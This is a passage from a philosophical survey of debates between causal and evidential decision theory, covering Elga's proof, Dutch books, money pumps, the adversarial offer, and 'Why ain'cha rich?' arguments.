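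Ahmed argues that causalists are not entitled to delete the payoffs that cannot occur. Doing so would leave −$1 for Bet 1 and +$1 for Bet 2, and CDT would recommend Bet 2. But causalists weight each payoff by the agent's unconditional credence in the state, and Suzie has some credence in P before she chooses, so the $10 counts in favour of Bet 1. Ahmed reports that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT doesn't recommend Bet 1.

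One could defend that position by saying that Suzie does affect the distant past. Some philosophers think of causes as means by which agents control things, and on that view her act might count as a cause of the conditions that determined it. Ahmed finds this account of causation hard to accept because it would make every human action in a deterministic world a cause of its own causes.

The causalist might instead say that the case refutes only the combination of determinism and free choice. Ahmed answers with a version in which the laws are chancy. Suppose the laws make some past condition Q 20% likely given that Suzie takes the first of two new bets and 80% likely given that she takes the second. The first bet pays $3 if Q holds and loses $1 otherwise, while the second pays $1 if Q holds and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends the first bet because it leaves her $2 better off than the second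 whether or not Q holds. But the expected payoff conditional on taking the first bet is −$0.20, compared with +$0.20 for the second. This version answers the objection, but the loss is now expected rather than certain, so there is again room to dispute how the average should be taken.

### Elga's proof

Ahmed argued against particular versions of CDT, so other versions might still escape his arguments. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a proof covering a family of theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging the outcomes under that supposition. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT belong to this family but differ in how they suppose the act.

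Let D be a deterministic theory of nature that the agent thinks is probably true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she now raises her hand. Elga gives the agent two decision problems, and her credences are the same in both.

In "Betting on the laws", an agent raises her hand to endorse the proposition D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about speaking the truth. She thinks D is probably true, so it seems she should raise her hand.

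In "Newcomb on the past", the agent strongly wants H to be true and slightly prefers not to raise her hand. She cannot affect H, so by causal dominance she should keep her hand down, just as she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

No theory in the family can give both answers. The following table shows the probabilities that such a theory assigns to the four combinations of H and D when it supposes each act:

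| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. For example, if D and H are both true, she raises her hand, so she cannot keep it down.

Raising her hand to endorse D is the better choice only if D is more probable on the supposition that she raises it than "not D" is on the supposition that she doesn't:

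a > d + f

In the Newcomb problem, keeping her hand down must be better however small her preference for doing so. That requires H to be at least as probable when she keeps it down as when she raises it:

a + b ≤ d

The last line implies that a is no greater than d, but the line before it implies that a is greater than d. So the causalist has to give up one of the two answers or leave this family of theories. Elga, himself a causalist, thinks each option is viable and wishes he did not have to choose.

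### Fusco's reply

The proof uses the same credences for both problems. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies that the agent can start with the same credences in each problem but have different ones by the time she acts. A similar shift in credences keeps the man in Damascus changing his mind, but here the shift can reinforce whichever choice she leans toward.

In Fusco's example, an agent can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. If she begins with a credence of 0.75 that he expected her to stay, staying has a causal expectation of $7.50 and going $3.75. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more and more confident that she will stay.

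Suppose she instead faces a Newcomb problem in the same two towns, with the same initial credences. She has $20 in the bank if a predictor expected her to stay. Either way, she can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus, so she becomes confident that she will go. Her credences about the prediction end up quite different in the two problems. Fusco thinks the same can happen with Elga's pair, so that the agent raises her hand in one problem and keeps it down in the other without contradiction.

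If she faces both problems at once, she has a single new problem with combined payoffs. In the New Jersey example, staying pays $30 or $0 and going pays $25 or $20, depending on the prediction. Neither act dominates, so the fact that CDT recommends two-boxing doesn't settle what she should do.

This reply doesn't help Suzie. Bet 1 is $9 better whatever her credence in P, so deliberating only makes her more confident that she will take it, and therefore that P is false. She ends up expecting to lose $1 on Bet 1 and believing that Bet 2 would have cost her $10.

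Another of Elga's results bears directly on the definition of sure loss. Suppose the causalist tries to hold both H and D fixed, so that their probabilities are the same whichever act he supposes. In the table above, this means that a + b = d and a = e. The second row must add up to 1, so

d + e + f = 2a + b + f = 1

and a cannot be more than one half. But a is now simply the agent's credence in D, which is more than one half by assumption. Changing her credences during deliberation won't help as long as she still thinks D is probable.

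A sure loss is a loss in every cell of a partition of states that the agent cannot affect. Elga's result shows that no partition can hold both the distant past and the laws of nature fixed in these problems, even though both seem beyond the agent's influence.

One response is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr argues that in a deterministic world the past would have been slightly different if we had acted differently. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a version of CDT based on such conditionals agrees with Ahmed's recommendations. But Kment constructs a matching counterexample in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* by changing P to refer to yesterday's actual state of the universe and to whatever the laws may be. The new proposition has the same truth value whichever act we suppose on Dorr's account, and CDT again recommends the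 bet that is certain to lose.

Other causalists blame the account of conditionals. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren propose either adding impossible worlds to the standard account or changing how the problem cases are described. Gallow similarly argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some puzzles about choosing with foreknowledge are problems for theories of supposition, not for CDT.

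### Payoffs that the laws rule out

Suzie has to take one of the bets, but Sandgren and Williamson describe an agent who could walk away. Simone is certain of determinism. She may bet on a proposition about the past in which she has a credence of 0.99, winning a car worth $10,000 if it is true and losing $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. At her present credences, betting has a causal expectation of

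0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90

but the only thing that can actually happen if she bets is that she loses $10.

Sandgren and Williamson think Simone should ignore the car, because she could win it only by breaking a law of nature. In their modified theory, the agent sets aside, for each act, any state in which that act would break the laws, rescales her credences in the remaining states to add up to 1, and calculates the causal expectation. Betting is now worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth $0. For Suzie, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth +$1, so she takes Bet 2.

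EDT assigns these same values, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that they have adopted EDT. On their account, Simone ignores the car because trying to win it would be futile, not because betting would be bad news. They accept Ahmed's point that ordinary CDT must count the impossible payoffs, but think a causalist may first decide which payoffs are worth considering and then take a causal average of those.

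Some causalists would rather say that Suzie and Simone have no decision to make. James Joyce argues that if each state allows only one act, an agent who asks which act to choose is really trying to find out which state she is in. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which advice still seems possible:

| | P (determines act 2) | Q (determines act 1) | R (determines act 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
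| Act 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Act 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems that Barbara should choose act 2 and Ian act 1, but on Joyce's view there is no advice to give either of them.

The modified theory has difficulties when the agent is less than certain. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that the past and the laws settle her choice. If she may ignore a payoff only when she is certain that getting it would break a law, she has to count all four payoffs again and take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open.

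It is also unclear how much of CDT would remain. If the laws guarantee the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the same steps leave $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both as the only possible payoffs. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) doubts that CDT can preserve two-boxing in every version of the problem.

On Kment's account, an agent should hold fixed every fact that she is certain her decision doesn't affect, including the laws, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. He shows that this amounts to a mixture of evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). The agent follows EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, follows CDT on the assumption that they don't, and averages the results. In Newcomb's problem, she should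 take one box if she is certain that such facts determine her choice, even if the predictor is fallible, and both boxes if she is certain that they don't.

The two proposals give the same result for the adversarial offer if the laws guarantee that the seller's prediction is correct, as they might if the buyer were a computer program and she had its source code. Both exclude the $2 gains, so the buyer declines. The proposals can give different results for the original seller, who is right 75% of the time. Her predictions don't determine what the buyer does, so on Sandgren and Williamson's theory all the payoffs still count and he still buys a box. On Kment's theory, he declines if he is certain that facts beyond his influence determine his choice.

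A causalist who accepts either proposal has some reason to call the infallible version a Dutch book, since buying a box loses in every state in which the laws of nature allow the buyer to buy it. "Die-hard causalists", as Sandgren and Williamson call them, would keep the impossible payoffs in the calculation and tell Simone to bet.

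## What each standard of exploitability presupposes about rationality

An agent who pays $1.20 for tickets on both rain and no rain loses $0.20 whatever the weather, but it takes an argument to get from that loss to the conclusion that she is irrational. The argument has four premises:

- The agent finds each bet acceptable at a price that matches her credence.
- If she finds several bets acceptable singly, she finds them acceptable together.
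- The bookie knows nothing relevant that she doesn't know.
- Her exposure to a loss that she could have foreseen and avoided reveals a defect in her.

Philosophers have disputed all four. Critics of CDT can do without some of them, but an argument from an expected loss needs an extra premise about how to calculate the expectation.

### Pricing a single bet

Pruss (2014) questions whether an agent with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain would really pay $0.60 for each ticket. The price of the rain ticket comes from valuing it at 0.6 × $1. But suppose she considers the whole purchase, which gains her $0.40 if it rains and loses her $0.60 if it doesn't, and weights each result by her own credence in it:

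0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will stay dry, and a bookie offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. The usual calculation weights the possible loss on the rain ticket by 0.4, which is one minus her credence in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds that weight into its formula for the expected value of a bet. On this calculation she would pay up to $0.60 for each ticket, and if she bought both at that price she would lose $0.20 whatever the weather. If she instead weighted the loss by 0.6, her actual credence that it will stay dry, she would pay at most $0.50 for each ticket, and a bookie who sold her both at that price would make nothing. So the Dutch book argument against her credences assumes a particular way of pricing bets, and an agent with incoherent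 credences might use another.

Hájek has raised a different problem. If the agent considers $0.60 a fair price for each ticket, she is as willing to sell at that price as to buy. Someone who bought both tickets from her would pay $1.20 and collect $1, so she would be sure to gain $0.20. Whenever an agent's fair prices allow a Dutch book, they also allow a "good book" like this one, because reversing every bet turns the sure loss into a sure gain. It is unclear, therefore, why incoherence should count as exposure to loss any more than as an opportunity for gain. Hájek's solution is to consider bets that favour the agent as well as fair ones. Coherent agents can then make a sure gain too, since someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain would buy both tickets at $0.40 each, but only an incoherent agent would accept a sure loss.

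A credence and a betting price can also fail to match when placing the bet is connected with its outcome. Schwarz points out that someone may be confident of a proposition and still be right to pay very little for a bet on it, because buying the bet would make the proposition false. For example, she may be nearly sure that she will not bet today. Hájek extends the point to correlations, where the price, the stake or the mere placing of a bet may be evidence about how it will turn out.

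The adversarial offer is such a case, because buying a box is evidence that it is empty. Someone who doubts that credences determine prices in such cases can't use the ordinary Dutch book argument. Critics of CDT don't need that argument, because they already have a proof that CDT recommends buying a box, and it doesn't require a general link between credences and prices.

### Combining bets

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes a traveller who has $2, needs $1 for the bus, and would rather spend $6 on a cab. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and would make the same bet on five. But he won't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. There is nothing wrong with his refusing the pair, although he would accept either bet alone.

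Armendt replies that the dollar amounts leave out the walk home, which the traveller also cares about. If we state the payoffs in units of value instead, the example no longer works. The traveller might still insist that two losses together matter more to him than their sum. In that case, Armendt says, the traveller should have objected earlier, when the argument assumed that the odds he will accept stay the same as the stakes grow. Armendt admits that this reply gives no reason why a pair of bets couldn't be worth more than the sum of its parts.

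What one bet is about can also affect whether another is worth taking. In Schwarz's example, an agent has bet a large sum that she will buy no more bets today, so she may sensibly refuse the next one even if it would be a good bet on its own.

The premise is harder to defend when there are infinitely many bets. Hájek recounts a case by Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may take as many as she likes, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking by itself, but if she takes them all, she ends up worse off than if she had taken none. The three philosophers conclude that a perfectly rational person can be open to an infinite Dutch book.

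None of this affects the adversarial offer, because the buyer makes only one purchase. In this respect the argument from expected loss assumes less than the Dutch book argument. When critics string several transactions together to get a sure loss, they need the premise about combining returns, and they also face the question of whether losses spread over time count at all.

### From a loss to a defect

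The agent may never meet a bookie, and Hájek compares the threat of exploitation to the risk of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go there face that risk, but it is hardly a reason to stay away. Even a real practical penalty might not show that the agent's beliefs are at fault. David Christensen imagines a "Bayesian Thought Police" who torture people with incoherent credences. Coherence would then be prudent, but we would have learned nothing about what makes a belief reasonable.

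On Armendt's account, which develops ideas of Ramsey and Skyrms, the bookie is only a dramatic device. Suppose an agent will pay $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if a die lands on five, and the same for a ticket on six, but values a ticket on "five or six" at $0.30. The two separate tickets together pay the same as the combined one. So a bookie can sell her the pair for $0.40, buy the combined ticket from her for $0.30, and keep $0.10, since the later payments cancel out. Armendt calls her fault "divided-mind inconsistency" because she gives the same thing two different values at the same time, and both guide her choices. She has this fault whether or not anyone exploits it. It may be minor, and a large enough reward could make it worth having.

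Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks this puts the fault in the wrong place. If someone with beliefs but no preferences thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with her beliefs, even though she has no preferences that could be inconsistent. He proposes instead that a credence *sanctions* certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even if its holder has no inclination to bet. If we can work out by reasoning alone how to inflict a sure loss at those odds, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

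Neither account helps much against CDT. The buyer in the adversarial offer has coherent credences about what the seller predicted, so Christensen's version gives no grounds for faulting him. To use Armendt's version, a critic would have to show that the buyer values something in two ways at once. The obvious candidate is box 2. In the earlier example, he values it at $2.10 before he buys it and knows he will value it at $0.75 afterwards. But only the first value guides his choice, and he adopts the second when he gets new evidence. A causalist can say he has changed his mind for a good reason.

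A critic may do better to object to the loss itself. A decision theory is supposed to help agents get what they want, so it seems fair to judge it partly by results, even if it was always a little odd to test beliefs by their financial effects. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch book arguments. They think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but go no further with them.

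Not every poor result counts against a decision theory, however, because every theory does badly in some problem, such as one that rewards people for following a rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for voluntary losses. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, similarly asks whether the agent pays for something she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance what choices she would face. Gustafsson also notes that money matters here only because the agent wants it, since losing money one doesn't care about isn't irrational.

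### What an expected loss requires

We can identify a sure loss from the payoffs alone. An expected loss also depends on a probability function and a rule for applying it to acts, and changing either can turn the expected loss into an expected gain.

Take the earlier buyer who thought box 2 had a 0.7 chance of being full. The expected result of his buying it is as follows, with the last row added for a seller who remembers that she predicted box 2:

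| Whose probabilities | Rule | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's | Causal expectation | +$1.10 |
| The buyer's | Conditional expectation | −$0.25 |
| The seller's | Either | −$1.00 |

The first two rows come from the same person with the same opinions about the seller's accuracy. The main dispute between EDT and CDT is which of the two rules is right, so a critic can't assume an answer without argument.

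An intermediate standard also requires no probabilities. Hájek describes a "semi-Dutch book", which Abner Shimony introduced in 1955, as a set of bets that can at best break even and that loses money in at least one possible outcome. The adversarial offer does not meet this standard either, because buying box 1 gains $2 if the seller predicted either of the other options.

Accepting an expected loss can be a worse failing than accepting a sure one. As Hájek points out, it is better to lose a penny for certain than to take a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Someone who avoided every sure loss but accepted gambles like that one would be a poor model of rationality. But this comparison is persuasive because everyone would calculate the gamble's expected value in the same way. Choosing the gamble isn't evidence about how it will turn out, so EDT and CDT agree that it is terrible.

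A guaranteed loss doesn't always show irrationality either. Water could not have been anything other than H₂O, so a bet that it is something else is bound to lose, yet a person who knows no chemistry might reasonably make it. Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a stricter test, on which a set of bets shows incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The tickets on rain and no rain meet this test, because exactly one of them pays whatever "rain" means. The bet about water doesn't, because it would win if "water" meant whisky. Buying a box from an infallible seller doesn't either, because the loss follows from her infallibility rather than from the logical form of the purchase.

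### Losing to someone who knows more

Suppose a customer has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow, and a meteorologist sells her a ticket for $0.45 that pays $1 if it does. She expects to gain $0.05. He has seen the satellite pictures and puts the chance of rain at 0.1, so he expects to gain $0.35. She has an expected loss by his probabilities because he knows more, not because she is irrational. Her credences are coherent, and she has made sensible use of what she knows.

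If the meteorologist always knew tomorrow's weather, he could take her money with certainty by selling her a ticket on rain before every dry day and a ticket on no rain before every wet one. She would lose $0.45 a day whatever the weather, without violating any law of probability. Hájek denies that an all-knowing bookie can expose a coherent agent to losses "come what may". He is right about any fixed set of bets, because each ticket would have paid her if the weather had been different. The meteorologist makes her loss certain by changing his offers with the weather.

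Gustafsson excludes such cases by requiring that the exploiter use no knowledge that the agent lacks. He also mentions a suggestion by Briggs that exploitation counts against an agent's rationality only if the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. By that standard, the meteorologist's profit is not evidence that a customer is irrational if the customer doesn't know how the meteorologist chooses his offers.

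*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) proves a limit on how far ignorance alone can be exploited when there are finitely many states. If the less informed person's credences are a weighted average of the credences that the better informed one might come to have, then no single trade exists that she expects to gain from and he never expects to lose on, whatever he has learned. Suppose the meteorologist's forecast is always either 0.1 or 0.9, and the customer's credence is 0.5, the average of the two. If he had to sell her the same ticket on rain for $0.45 every day, he would expect to gain $0.35 on some days and lose $0.45 on others. He can rely on a profit only by choosing his offers after he has seen the pictures.

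The seller in the adversarial offer sells either box for $1 whatever she predicted, so the buyer learns nothing about the boxes' contents from her offer. She does know what she predicted, which he doesn't, but in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version with an outside predictor, she knows no more about the contents than he does. She still expects to make $0.25 on a sale, and she calculates this from a probability, 0.75, on which she and the buyer agree.

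A causalist might reply that the exploitation still depends indirectly on superior knowledge, since the predictor knows which box is empty and a buyer who also knew this could pick a full one and gain $2. That is true, but it doesn't excuse the buyer as ignorance excuses the meteorologist's customer, who would stop buying if she found out how he chose her tickets. The buyer knows from the start how the predictor fills the boxes and how often the predictions are right, and he buys one anyway. The case therefore satisfies Briggs's condition and, with an outside predictor, Gustafsson's as well. To defend the purchase, the causalist has to argue that the buyer is right to disregard the evidence his own choice provides.

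### How large a sure loss can be

Doubling the stakes doubles a sure loss, so the dollar amount alone doesn't show how incoherent an agent is. Philosophers have looked for better measures. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses Julia Staffel's result that there is always a way to move incoherent credences towards coherence that is certain to make them both more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

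Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, give an exact limit for machine-learning models that make predictions and update them on new data. They call a model coherent if its present prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the update. To limit the stakes, they treat the model as a trader whose wealth must always cover the most it might have to pay on the contracts it has sold. Let D be the total variation distance between the present prediction and the expected later one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The largest fraction of the model's wealth that a bookmaker can take as a sure loss is

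D / (1 + D)

Suppose a model with $120 gives rain a probability of 0.6. It is about to receive a barometer reading, and it considers two readings equally likely, one of which would move its prediction to 0.5 and the other to 0.3. Its expected later prediction is 0.4, so D is 0.2 and the formula gives one sixth. The bookmaker collects it in three trades:

1. He sells the model a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $60.
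2. He pays the model $40 for a contract under which it will pay him $100 times its own later probability of rain.
3. After the reading, he buys from the model a ticket that pays him $100 if it rains, at the model's new price.

The first two trades leave the model with $100. If its new probability is 0.5, it pays $50 on the contract and receives $50 for the ticket. If the probability is 0.3, both payments are $30. The two rain tickets then cancel out, so the model finishes with $100 in every case and has lost $20 of its $120.

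No other set of trades can take more. The fraction lost, L, is at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs of the bets on rain made before the update. The limit on liability caps that spread at 1 − L of the model's wealth. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula. Since D cannot exceed 1, a sure loss under these rules is at most half of the model's wealth.

The figure measures inconsistency but not accuracy, and a model can predict well and still be incoherent. In the experiments by Reason and colleagues, incoherence led formulas that should have agreed to choose different training data, but how much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the model was.

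The buyer in the adversarial offer would score zero on this measure if he updated his credences by standard conditioning on what he learns. His credence that box 2 is full drops when he buys it, but it would have risen if he had bought box 1. These changes cancel out when averaged over what he thinks he might do. A bookmaker who could trade only at prices set by the buyer's credences could not guarantee a profit from him. To construct a sure loss for such a buyer, a critic has to use the choices that CDT tells the buyer to make.

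## The charge that expected-loss arguments beg the question

In the adversarial offer, the buyer loses money by doing what CDT recommends, but he loses it only on average. We can set out Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. CDT tells the buyer to buy one of the boxes.
2. Buying a box has a negative expected payoff.
3. A rational agent doesn't choose an option with a negative expected payoff when declining costs nothing.
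4. Therefore CDT is wrong.

Premise 1 follows from the proof that some box always has a causal expectation of at least $0.50. The other two premises raise a difficulty because the word "expected" in them can mean two things.

| Meaning of "expected" | Is premise 2 true? | Does a causalist accept premise 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | Yes (−$0.25) | No |
| Causal expectation | No (at least +$0.50) | Yes |

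So a causalist can reject the argument whichever meaning the critic chooses. He agrees that buying has a negative conditional expectation, but he denies that conditional expectations should guide choice. He thinks causal expectations should guide it, and the box he buys has a positive one. If a critic used the conditional expectation in premise 2 and the causal one in premise 3, a causalist would accept both premises, but the conclusion wouldn't follow.

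Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that "the very meaning of 'expectations' is the subject of the debate", and give this as a reason to look for a sure loss as well. Wells makes the same complaint in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* about a common argument for one-boxing. That argument starts from the claim that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. The expected return here is the conditional expectation, so anyone who grants the claim has already granted EDT.

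Premise 3 assumes much less than that. On its conditional reading, it requires only that an agent avoid a negative conditional expectation when zero is available, not that he maximise conditional expectation. Someone can accept it and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing has a conditional expectation of $101,000. The premise also can't conflict with causal dominance. An act that does better than declining in every state makes money in every state, so its average payoff is positive however we weight the states. A causalist could therefore accept premise 3 and keep the dominance argument for two-boxing, giving up only the claim that causal expectations settle every choice.

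Still, a committed causalist has a reason to reject the expected-loss argument. The conditional expectation is negative only because buying a box is evidence that it is empty, and he thinks evidence about things he can't affect shouldn't count for or against an act. To persuade him, critics have to show that the expected loss matters by standards he already accepts.

### Who expects the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller expects a profit whether she follows CDT or EDT. Making the offer is no evidence about what the boxes contain, so if an outside predictor filled them, she expects the same $0.25 per sale under either theory. Her gain is the buyer's loss, yet they have the same information and each expects to gain, so it looks as if one of them has miscalculated.

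Causalists answer that the seller and the buyer are calculating different things. The seller is forecasting how much money will change hands, while the buyer is asking what each option would bring him, given what is already in the boxes. An accurate forecast about people who choose an option often gives no reason to choose or avoid it. For example, an insurer may rightly expect to pay out more on customers who take a certain heart drug, because people with weak hearts take it, but that is no reason for a patient to stop taking it.

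The analogy fails at one point, though. The seller thinks the buyer would have been better off declining, by $0.25 on average, and the buyer agrees as soon as he has paid. The insurer doesn't think the patients would live longer without the drug.

This allows the critic to restate premise 3 without mentioning conditional expectations: a rational agent doesn't choose an option if he knows that, once he has chosen it, he will think declining would have been better. Causalists who insist on ratifiable acts already accept something stronger. But a buyer who was sure he would decline would have second thoughts too, since he would expect to make at least

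0.75 × 3 − 1 = $1.25

by buying either box. His second thoughts about buying show that something is wrong with it, but by the same test something is wrong with declining, and the amount at stake is larger.

Observers can also foresee the loss. The buyer's sister, who knows only what he knows, would bet at even odds that whichever box he buys is empty, even if she were a causalist herself. The buyer can make the same forecast about himself the day before. Her forecast seems a good reason for her to tell him to decline. The causalist can reply by appealing again to the well-informed friend from Newcomb's problem, who would always signal "both". In the adversarial offer, this friend would always name a box with $3 in it and never signal "decline", because at least one box is full.

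That reply is weaker here than it was in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer knew what her friend would signal, so she could follow the advice without hearing it. The buyer knows only that his friend would name some box, and if he guesses which, he will probably be wrong, since the predictor has allowed for his guess.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long argued from foreseeable results. Ahmed and Price (2011) give a version in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. As Weatherson sets it out, the argument starts from the premises that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing and that everyone can see this. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows the choice CDT forbids will do better on average, it is rational to make that choice.

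The argument is named after a taunt that Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, tried to answer on behalf of two-boxers. He replies that they never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people he expected to choose irrationally. Lewis calls such irrationality "richly pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that it causes the reward. Joyce similarly holds that the two-boxer, unlike the one-boxer, makes the best of her situation.

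Wells illustrates this reply with a problem called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue has blue eyes and takes only the opaque box, while Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue gets far richer, but only because of eye colour, and gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind each time. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to detect a neural property common among one-boxers, Wells thinks we should explain their wealth in the same way.

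Being richer can still be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same chances. In another of Wells's examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and an agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. The only explanation for the difference is that the second group chose badly.

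Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the two-boxers' reply the "opportunity defence" and argues that many philosophers can't consistently use it. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Philosophers who rely on these cases usually say he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this must give up the opportunity defence.

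Adam Bales objects that the argument from riches assumes what it sets out to prove. Bales proposes that a comparison between agents is fair only if their circumstances are alike except for their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Neither side should dispute this condition, but they disagree about what "making a difference" means. If it means causing, the comparison is unfair, because one-boxers and two-boxers face boxes with different contents and their choices didn't cause that difference. If it means providing evidence, the comparison is fair, because the contents are among the things their choices make a difference to. So the argument works only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, and with it CDT.

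### Lewis's standoff

Lewis had reached a similar conclusion. He wanted to show that a predictor can make any kind of rationality unprofitable, which would have forced both sides to accept the two-boxers' moral, but he found that followers of EDT can consistently deny that moral.

Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that he will leave the million only for people who he thinks will choose irrationally by EDT's standard. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when the million is more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. There are three possibilities:

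- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the million is nearly certain given one-boxing and very unlikely given two-boxing. One-boxing is then rational by EDT's standard.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the million is nearly certain given two-boxing and very unlikely given one-boxing. Two-boxing is then rational.
- If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational and he never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they aren't tied.

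Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out his plan. A follower of EDT never has to say she foresaw that the rewards would go to people who chose irrationally by her standard, since foreseeing it would have made their choice rational by that standard. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

The same circularity affects premise 3. When declining is worth nothing, EDT never recommends an option with a negative conditional expectation, because declining would have a higher one, and CDT likewise never recommends an option with a negative causal expectation. Each theory automatically passes its own version of the test, so a critic gains nothing by pointing out that EDT passes the conditional version.

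### Which people to compare

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that appeals to riches beg the question whichever side makes them. Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which they seem to favour CDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent picks one of the two bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, the Red Sox bet brings $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that it will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So a follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, and her average result is

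0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70

while a follower of CDT always bets on the Yankees and averages +$0.70.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks we should compare only people who had the same information when they chose. Among people who heard that they would win, those who bet on the Red Sox did better, and the same is true among people who heard that they would lose.

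Schwarz would compare people for whom all the relevant facts outside their control were the same. In Newcomb's problem this means grouping them by what was in the opaque box, and within each group two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Supporters of functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, seem to group people even more broadly, ignoring what they see in the boxes. Schwarz admits to having no argument that would persuade an opponent to accept the preferred grouping, and thinks nobody else has one either.

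Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the dispute as a question about experimental design. An experimenter who wanted to know what one-boxing causes would hold the contents of the boxes fixed, vary the act, and find that one-boxing costs $1,000. If she wanted to know what following a decision theory causes, she would vary which theory people follow before the prediction is made, and find that theories that recommend one-boxing make people rich. Greene doesn't think this vindicates EDT, because when the boxes are transparent its followers take both and mostly end up poor.

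Greene's approach lets a critic of CDT avoid conditional expectations. Following CDT causes the buyer in the adversarial offer to lose $0.25 on average, because the predictor fills the boxes in response to how the buyer is disposed to choose. A causalist can agree with this, and Schwarz says that everyone accepts the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem, that if you could decide before the prediction whether to be a one-boxer, you should decide to be one. But the agent in Newcomb's problem and the buyer both choose after the prediction. The two sides would then disagree about whether to judge a decision theory by the effects of the acts it recommends or by the effects of following it.

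### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson constructs a game in which EDT does much worse than one version of CDT, to show that evidentialists can't coherently argue from riches. A fair coin lands and only the player, Chooser, sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and then Demon, who has heard the announcement, guesses how the coin landed. Demon is rewarded for guessing correctly, and Chooser receives the following payoffs:

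| Coin | Chooser's announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

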